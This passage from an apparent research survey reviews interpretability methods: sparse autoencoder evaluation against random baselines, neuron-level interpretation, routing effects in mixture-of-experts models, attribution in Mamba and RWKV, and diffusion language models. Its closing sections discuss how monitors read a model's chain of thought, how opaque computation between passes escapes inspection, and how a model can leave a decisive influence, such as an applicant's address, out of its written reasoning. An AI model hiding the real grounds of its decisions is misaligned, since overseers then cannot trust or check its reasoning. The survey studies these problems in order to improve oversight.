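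Another score, loss recovered, can be high even when the SAE makes the model much worse at predicting text. It compares the increase in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations with the increase when zeros replace them. If the loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 12.0 with zeros but only 2.5 with the SAE, the SAE "recovers" 95%. Yet an increase of 0.5 can be large. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a leading SAE at a single layer usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

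### Known features that SAEs missed

With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check whether an SAE has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together. They gave each SAE 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, matching numbers that nobody knows for a real model. They then compared each true feature with the closest direction in the SAE.

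In the easier setting, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which arrange their units in a hierarchy) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit, which leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct an activation.

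In the more realistic setting, some features were active in one sample in 16 and others in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activations, so an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding much else. Missing the rare features is a problem for auditors, since a dangerous behaviour may well be rare.

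The features in these data are independent, unlike those in language. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its average best cosine similarity was 0.64 with 20 active units. The other designs scored 0.31 to 0.44, although they explained 77–84% of the variance.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the scores fall when an SAE cannot learn properly. They trained a normal SAE and three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder keeps its random starting directions. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder keeps its random weights, so the SAE learns only the threshold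 at which each unit counts as active and what the unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the best handicapped version scored 0.87 on automatic explanation, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Their scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The best handicapped version was picked separately for each score. The table shows the BatchTopK results for every handicapped version, including results from layer 16 of Llama 3 8B.

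| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma | Probing, Gemma | Editing, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Editing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

A probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, because random directions score 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that random directions score this high because, among tens of thousands of units, some will track almost any concept by chance.

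Training an SAE still has some benefit. Across the two models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The close editing scores on Llama are weak evidence about the frozen SAEs, since even the fully trained one scored only 0.53, barely above the score for an edit that changes nothing.

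The soft-frozen decoder, which supplies the most striking matches, is also less random than its name suggests. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A unit that starts at a random direction r can end at 0.8r + 0.6t, where t is the most useful direction at right angles to r. Its similarity to t is then 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more to any starting direction, but a unit can still carry useful information about a feature at a similarity of 0.6. When they raised the minimum to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Those scores are harder to attribute to changes in the directions, though a unit can still reach a similarity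 of about 0.3 to t.

The automatic explanation score depends only on which texts activate a unit, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn sensible patterns when the decoder is frozen, so a high score in that case is not very surprising. When the team froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7, so learning made a large difference on this measure.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random starts, and comparing the gap on each score separately. They also found that frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as a trained one on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over. That conclusion is too strong, because if the scores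 do not distinguish learned features from random ones, they cannot establish whether TopK found the real features in Gemma.

### SAEs on random transformers

A researcher can also train a normal SAE, rather than a handicapped one, on a model that has learned nothing, much as Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the vectors that represent input tokens or leaving those vectors as trained. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word produced a different input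 each time it appeared.

They trained TopK SAEs on each version and sampled 100 units from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each unit, then judged whether highlighted words in new texts activated the unit. For the largest Pythia model, the explanation scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance and other reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random models. In the smallest models, though, the random versions had noticeably lower explanation scores.

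A different measure did separate them. For each unit, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A unit that is active only on the word "the" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight words has an entropy of 3 (using base-2 logarithms). In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so most units there detected only one word or a few. Such units get good explanation scores because "active on the word 'the'" is an easy description to write and to apply.

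Entropy cannot replace the other scores. The noise control had high entropy at every layer because its units had no consistent words to respond to. High entropy suggests abstraction only if the unit also has a description that works.

Heap and colleagues themselves raise a reasonable defence of SAEs. Text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most sentences, and a random network does not destroy that structure. Each word still enters as its own fixed vector, and random layers transform it in a consistent way. An SAE that finds a unit for "the" in a random model may be correctly describing what little that model does. In a toy example, the team mixed three sparse signals into two numbers, passed them through a small random network, and found that the sparse structure could survive. They also considered whether random networks might add sparse structure, and left open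 which explanation is right.

If the defence is correct, the SAE's results are not false, but a researcher could still mistake a well-described unit for something the model learned. The risk of this mistake depends on the data. Earlier work on chess-playing models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not already sparse in the input, whereas words are.

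### Rare units that disappear when the wording changes

TopK did best on artificial data, but it has its own weakness. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested units for sensitivity, which they define as the probability that a unit active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. If an auditor tracks a unit for "requests a password", that unit should stay active when the user phrases the request differently.

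The team trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths (the total number of units) and three values of k (the number of units kept for each activation). They looked mainly at rare units, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

| k | Sensitivity of rare units, averaged over widths | Examples with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

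Width made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction moved in the opposite direction from sensitivity. In the widest SAE, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k grew. A researcher who chose k by reconstruction alone would therefore pick the setting with the least stable rare units.

This happens because TopK keeps a unit only if its score is among the k highest, so a unit just above the cutoff can drop out after a tiny change. In one example, a rare unit ranked last of the 128 units kept, only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that preserved the meaning, it ranked 155th and was no longer active. Across all active units, 94% of those nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Part of the decline in the table may occur because a larger k adds weaker activations to the average, and those are the most likely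 to drop out.

Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when a unit active on the original text does not rank clearly above its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to design the penalty, the sensitivity of rare units rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. The penalty helped less in a Qwen model, where sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946, and in Gemma 2 9B sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.639.

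The study measured sensitivity on activations averaged over a whole text, but the SAEs learned to reconstruct activations from single tokens. The figures may therefore differ for an auditor who works token by token. Some rare units may track a particular wording, in which case they should disappear. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the lost units represented concepts a person would recognise.

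### The case for studying neurons directly

Researchers train sparse autoencoders on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too tangled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for this. Cammarata had helped to produce some of that evidence. For instance, a neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape they share, according to a news summary by Newsroom America (2026). The last layer of Inception v1 had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

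Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that start with one idea and expand to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single thing.

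That flexibility is the main weakness, because a generous enough observer can find a connection between almost any two inputs. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Other studies test narrower claims. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE units do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%. A language model given a written description of a neuron could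 tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.

SAEs with frozen decoders also do well on this kind of score, so the 95% is not strong evidence by itself. Tigges and colleagues also ran two more demanding tests. In the first, they switched neurons off and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, which reversed 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. In the second, they used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

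The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model, and it looks less favourable in others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Because larger models have many more neurons, the number required for each token grew about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, explaining one prediction would involve more neurons as models grew.

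*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study supported by Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, and the study converts these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks like a typical polysemantic neuron because it is active on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

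They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. A fact did depend on many neurons, but generally on ones related to it. The 1% figure may be too low, because the Jacobian lens has blind spots and could miss second meanings.

These findings concern the MLP, while the SAEs that Korznikov, Heap and Huang tested read the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the two may differ because the residual stream has to carry everything that later layers need, so features are more likely to be compressed into overlapping directions there. Superposition inside the MLP as well would create too much interference. If this is right, clean neurons would remove one reason for using SAEs on an MLP, but the reason for using them on the residual stream would remain.

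A method's practical value depends on how it compares with the tools researchers would otherwise train. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods.

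## Mixture-of-experts, state-space and diffusion language models

Most of the results so far come from transformers that send every token through the same layers and generate text from left to right. Mixture-of-experts, state-space and diffusion language models each change part of that design. They generally keep a residual stream, so methods that only read or edit the stream often work on them with few changes. Methods that depend on a fixed set of components, an attention map or a single next token need to be adapted.

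### How routing complicates patching

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores every expert for the current token x, selects the k highest and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. Patching an activation changes the input to later routers, which may then select different experts. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes the effect of the patched activation hard to separate from the effect of the new routing.

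Suppose a later layer has two experts, and its router runs expert A if a number u in the residual stream is below 2 and expert B otherwise. A adds u to the correct answer's score, and B adds 2u. In the original run u is 1, so A runs and adds 1. A patch raises u to 3, so B runs and adds 6, and the researcher measures an effect of 5. If the researcher instead forces the router to keep A, the patched run adds 3 and the effect is 2, so the change of expert accounts for the other 3 points.

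Even this division depends on which expert the researcher holds fixed. If expert B is held fixed in both runs, raising u accounts for 4 points and the change of expert for 1. A patching result on such a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports whether the routing could change.

Routing has measurable effects in real models. *RouteVerify* (2026) studied nine models that judge whether a reasoning step is correct. Replacing the routing in all the routed layers with routing from another run changed the judgement in every model, by more than the size of the disturbance could explain. But the effect did not depend on which run supplied the routing, so it is not evidence that routing carries information about correctness.

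An inactive expert is a poor control when patching one expert at a time, because it contributes nothing and almost any active expert looks important beside it. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) therefore compared each selected expert with others active on the same token. In a Qwen3 model, one expert in layer 44 did more than any other active expert to restore the correct fact in 53 of 115 cases. Patching that expert raised the fact's score but did not make the fact the model's top answer. In Mixtral, which runs two experts per token, the selected expert restored less than the other one, even after the study scaled both patches to the same length.

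Removing an expert sometimes has the effect its label predicts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), switching off an expert associated with medical text lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was the largest effect reported for any expert, so it is not typical.

Searching for whole circuits is harder because tokens can take so many routes through the experts. In each layer, Gemma 4 26B-A4B selects 8 of 128 experts, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations.

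### Whether an expert has one topic

If each expert handled one kind of text, researchers could label the experts and interpret the router's choices directly. Two papers reach different conclusions about whether experts are this specialised. Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* (April 2026) that an expert typically performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue in *RouterInterp* (October 2026) that an expert serves many unrelated features. One expert they studied handles both C/C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

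Both teams adapted the automatic explanation test for SAE units, so that a language model uses each description to predict which texts involve an expert. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of correct detections among all detections (precision) with the share of true cases found (recall):

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

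| | *The Expert Strikes Back* | *RouterInterp* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | OLMoE-1B-7B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Basis for each description | 20 texts where the expert's weighted output is largest, and the words it promotes there | Texts for each of 45 SAE features that predict the expert, both with and without the expert running |
| Positive test examples | Texts where the expert's output is large | Texts with any token sent to the expert |
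| Positive and negative examples | 10 and 10 | 15 and 85 |
| F1 from always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Result | Above 0.8 for most experts | 0.60 on OLMoE, 0.49 on gpt-oss |

The ratio of positive to negative examples alone could explain much of the gap. A description that correctly flags 90% of positive examples and wrongly flags 20% of negative ones has an F1 of 18 / 21, or 0.86, with 10 of each. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, its F1 is 27 / 45.5, or 0.59.

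Lasy and colleagues also ran the earlier method on their own test. On gpt-oss it scored 0.38, compared with 0.30 for a simple list of the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert. On OLMoE the list did better, scoring 0.34 to the earlier method's 0.31, and 19% of the method's descriptions were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

This comparison favours RouterInterp, because the two methods describe different things. Herbst and colleagues chose texts by the size of the expert's output, because an expert can run on a token and add almost nothing. Their descriptions cover when an expert contributes most, while RouterInterp's cover when it runs at all. An expert could easily have one main task when judged by where it contributes most, and many when judged by where it runs.

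To test directly whether experts cover multiple topics, Lasy and colleagues grouped all SAE features into about 50 clusters by meaning, then counted how many clusters contained the 20 features that best predicted each expert. An expert with one topic should have all 20 in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss, in the deepest layer tested. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having a single topic. The result depends on whether the SAE features are meaningful and how finely the clustering divides them. For example, an expert that specialises in medicine would appear to have several topics if anatomy and diseases fell into separate clusters.

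Herbst and colleagues also tested their labels on new sentences. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they generated sentences containing a word that should activate the expert and a word it should promote. The expert usually ranked among the eight largest contributors to the second word, and it did not run in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts. The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so an expert can often reach the top eight just by being selected. The 80% figure is better evidence that the labels are specific, although it comes from short sentences written to fit the labels.

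An auditor who switches off an expert labelled for one topic may affect others, because even an accurately labelled expert may have other roles. Labels can also be inaccurate. Even RouterInterp's descriptions had a precision of only 0.47 on gpt-oss, so more than half of the texts they flagged did not use the expert.

### Neurons and autoencoders inside experts

The neurons inside experts may be easier to study than those in ordinary transformers. Herbst and colleagues trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 models, using only the best few neurons for each concept. With a single neuron, probes on experts often came close to their best accuracy, while probes on ordinary MLPs did much worse. Probes on OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than those on OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts.

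Part of this advantage may come from how the test was designed. The team probed each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. They also took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave mixture-of-experts models many more chances to succeed than a model with one MLP per layer.

SAEs can also use the routing. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small SAE, which runs only when the expert does. These SAEs explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. SAEs with the same total number of units, assigned by an expert's rank in the router's scores instead of its identity, explained 48.1%. Randomly reassigning the small SAEs to experts for each text reduced the figure to 38.7%.

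Some of this gain is automatic, because each expert's output can vary in at most 704 of the 2,816 available dimensions. Knowing which expert ran therefore narrows down the possible outputs even before training. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the gain this accounts for, or tested whether the units have meanings a person could recognise.

### What transfers to Mamba and RWKV

State-space models and related recurrent models, such as RWKV, have no attention map to read. Repeatedly substituting Mamba's memory update into itself does, however, give a formula for how much an earlier token s contributes at position t:

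weight(t, s) = Cₜ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aₛ₊₁ Bₛ

If B and C are 1 and every A is 0.5, a token two steps back has a weight of 0.25. In Mamba, A depends on the input, so a later token can reduce the weight of everything before it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* extends this approach to RWKV and other recurrent designs, so researchers can apply explanation methods built for attention. Unlike ordinary attention weights, the implicit weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

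These weights are not a full explanation, because they leave out other parts of the layer. Each channel also has its own map, so a Mamba model with only 370 million parameters has tens of thousands of them. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) combined the channels and included the layer's gate, its output step and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. They tested the result on a copying task, where the correct source of each token is known. Average precision (1 is perfect) rose from 0.49 with the implicit attention map to 0.86 with their best version on Mamba-2, and from 0.36 to 0.47 on Mamba-1.

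The method has to approximate Mamba's activation function, SiLU, because its output cannot be calculated separately for each token and then added up. If two tokens each contribute 1 to SiLU's input, the output is 1.76, but applying SiLU to each contribution separately gives 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso eliminated this error by removing SiLU from this part of the model, but that requires retraining the model.

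Methods that work on the residual stream needed less adaptation. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV: steering vectors, the tuned lens, and probes that recover the right answer from models fine-tuned to give wrong ones. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose concluded in the published version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), that most of the methods worked, and they improved some by using the models' compressed memory.

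Researchers have since adapted methods for editing facts and finding circuits to these models, with varying success, according to Barez and colleagues. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), which proposes a new steering method, notes that interpretability research had still led to few practical improvements in state-space models.

### More than one circuit in Mamba-2

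A method can find some components that matter in a state-space model and miss others that also matter. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied how Mamba responds to boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line. Δ, which controls how strongly a token overwrites the memory, is unusually large at these tokens. Mamba-1 computes Δ separately for each channel, while Mamba-2 groups channels into heads that share one Δ.

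The team switched off the output of the channels whose Δ rose at the start of a text but not at other boundaries. They measured the effect on loss in nats; an increase of one nat means that the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times less probability. In Mamba-1, this raised the loss on the first eight tokens more than switching off random channels did, by 3.76 nats in the smallest model and 2.13 in the largest, so the probe had found channels that mattered for these predictions.

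In Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang compared these heads (set A) with an equal number of heads with the highest activations (set B). In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. The table gives the increase in loss beyond the increase from random heads.

| Heads switched off | 1.3B, start of text | 1.3B, predicting new lines | 2.7B, start of text | 2.7B, predicting new lines |
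|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Set B | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Set A without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Set B without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Set B mattered at least as much as the set the original probe found. The shared heads explain part of this, but in every column at least one set still had a clear effect without them. In the 1.3B model, the heads found only by the original probe mattered less than random ones. A researcher using only that probe would have assigned many heads to the circuit without good reason and missed more important ones.

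Altering Δ in set A changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Δ was therefore a useful sign of which heads mattered, but it accounted for little of their effect. The comparison is imperfect because the intervention on Δ in Mamba-2 left a learned constant in place, so it did not remove Δ completely.

Switching off the heads in set A also stopped the 2.7B model from retrieving a fact from a 1,024-token text, reducing its success from 30 out of 30 to zero. Switching off other heads with similarly large Δ values left retrieval intact. In the largest Mamba-1 model, however, the equivalent control also reduced success to zero, so channels outside the selected set were essential too.

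Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing Δ across a head in Mamba-2 spreads the work over several overlapping sets. Grouping Mamba-1's channels at random did not reproduce the pattern, which fits their explanation, but Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differ in other ways. Jiang and Zhang recommend using a different probe to find a second set, then switching off the parts of each set that are not in the other.

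### Removing blocks from a hybrid model

Hybrid models combine state-space and attention blocks, and researchers often compare the two by removing blocks and measuring the loss of accuracy. In MambaVision-T, an image classifier, removing one attention block lowers accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, and removing one Mamba (state-space) block lowers it by 0.18. This difference may not mean that attention contributes more, because the attention blocks always come last within a stage of the network, and those positions could be more sensitive to any disturbance.

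Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this by comparing block removal with a control of equal size. They removed a block by replacing its output with the average output, and recorded how this changed the residual stream. The control applied the same change with its values shuffled across channels. For example, a change of (3, 0, −4) could become (−4, 3, 0), which has the same length of 5 but a different direction. If removing the block does no more harm than the shuffled change, the harm reflects the size and position of the change instead of what the block computed.

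The difference averaged −0.016 points over the blocks of MambaVision-T, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The same test found much larger differences in two attention-only image models, so it could detect content. But losing a block also reduced those models' accuracy more. Kousar and Zia therefore calculated a content share, the typical difference between real and shuffled damage divided by the typical real damage.

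| Model | Average accuracy lost per block, percentage points | Content share |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T, attention only | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small, attention only | 2.10 | 0.91 |

By this measure, MambaVision is similar to Swin-T, which also processes images in stages of decreasing resolution. The absolute difference is tiny mainly because removing any one block has little effect on MambaVision. The figure for MambaVision-B is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

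When all six Mamba blocks were removed together, MambaVision-T lost 3.9 points, nearly four times the sum of the individual losses. Without all six attention blocks, it lost 20.6 points, about seven times the sum. Shuffled changes caused losses of only 1.8 and 7.8 points, respectively, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle throughout each stage to preserve any reinforcement between changes. The blocks therefore carry content that the others can largely replace when only one is missing. The larger loss from removing attention could still be due to the position of those blocks.

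The team also tested whether the Mamba blocks make use of their ability to select information according to the input. They fixed Δ, B and C at their average values for each image position in all Mamba blocks at once. The resulting drop in accuracy was 20% to 32% of the drop from disabling the Mamba blocks entirely, depending on the model's size. Fixing them in one block at a time had lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, which could have suggested that selection hardly mattered.

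### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion language models

Many methods measure a model's behaviour by its next token, such as the "yes" or "no" that begins an answer. A diffusion language model has no single next token, and later words can influence earlier ones. The researcher therefore has to choose which position and pass to measure, and the result may not hold at other positions or passes.

Researchers can train SAEs on these models once they have made those choices. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 units on six layers each of Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They hid a random share of each text and trained one SAE on the hidden positions and another on the visible ones. For comparison, they trained SAEs on two ordinary models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Language models could describe the diffusion SAEs' units and use the descriptions to predict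 which texts activated them, but SAEs trained on random networks can also pass that kind of test.

In early layers of Dream and LLaDA, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes improved predictions. Wang and colleagues count this in the SAEs' favour, but a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. If the loss falls, the SAE has altered the computation, perhaps by removing noise, so the SAE with the lowest loss on these models is not necessarily the most faithful. Wang and colleagues' explained variance is also not comparable with the usual score, because they divide the error by the activations' total squared size instead of their variance. An SAE that always output the average activation would therefore score above zero instead of the usual zero.

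The units also worked for steering. The score below adds the increase in the target concept to 0.3 times the improvement in fluency, so a loss of fluency lowers the score. For Dream, the table gives the score for the better of the two SAEs.

| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

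Dream did better than Qwen in five of the six layers, by a wide margin in the last. But choosing the better of two SAEs helps Dream's score. The team also used the same range of steering strengths for both models, which does not make the total intervention equal, because steering Dream added the direction at every position in each of 30 passes. The results show that the units can steer Dream, but not that they represent concepts better than Qwen's.

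SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except in layer 27, where the base SAE increased the loss much more. Steering also worked best in layer 27, so someone reusing SAEs to save compute should retrain at least that layer's SAE.

Wang and colleagues then used the SAEs to compare three orders for filling in text on 800 school maths questions. Dream answered 8% correctly when it filled positions in random order, and 56% and 59% with two orders that started with the positions it was most confident about. With the better orders, the active units at hidden positions changed more in early passes and then settled. This analysis has no direct equivalent in a left-to-right model, but three orders are too few to show that these changes predict accuracy.

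### Reading the state between passes

Researchers can also examine a diffusion model's state between passes instead of between layers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies a Google DeepMind model that starts from random tokens instead of masked ones, so the distinction between hidden and visible positions in *DLM-Scope* does not directly apply. Each pass after the first receives the current draft and, for every position, an average of the token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities.

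If those vectors are unreadable, the model can do a great deal of computation that nobody can inspect. The team measured this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations that does not pass through a readable state. At the maximum of 48 passes, this depth was at most about 608,000 steps for DiffusionGemma and 21,000 for the matching Gemma 4 model, a ratio of 28.6. If the state between passes is readable, the ratio falls to 1.1.

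One test of whether the draft is readable reduced each vector to the information in a few likely tokens. Keeping either the eight most probable tokens or all those with a probability above 3% left performance on coding, maths and science benchmarks unchanged. Most tokens above the 3% threshold matched or resembled tokens at or near the same position in the final text. Many of the top eight had no clear meaning, because the model often gave its first choice nearly all the probability, and the other seven were arbitrary. The threshold is therefore better for reading a draft.

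DiffusionGemma's readable drafts do not fully explain how it reached its answer, because any token can change in any pass. Engels and colleagues found early evidence that the model reasoned out of order and that intermediate text influenced its answer. But monitors could extract about as much useful information from its outputs as from Gemma 4's. The team warns that this result may not hold for models trained differently, because it depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which pulls the vectors between passes towards those of real tokens.

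## Models whose reasoning is not written down

DiffusionGemma's drafts are useful to a monitor because they consist of words. Many other models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text, called the chain of thought, is the simplest analysis method and needs no access to activations. The reader is often another language model, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes. The method assumes that the steps that matter to the answer appear in the text.

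It is reasonable to assume that a model needs to write down some of its reasoning to solve hard problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many operations in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input to another pass through the layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to spot an intent to misbehave. It also acknowledges that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour and that developers' later design decisions could make it less effective. OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability* reports that models are easier to monitor when they write longer chains of thought.

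A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still leave out things a reader wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates the steps that led to an answer from the influences behind it, and proposes several levels of necessity instead of a yes or no. For example, a model assessing a loan application may need the text to work out the applicant's debts, and show that calculation in full, but never mention that the applicant's address influenced the decision.

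### How steps move from text into activations

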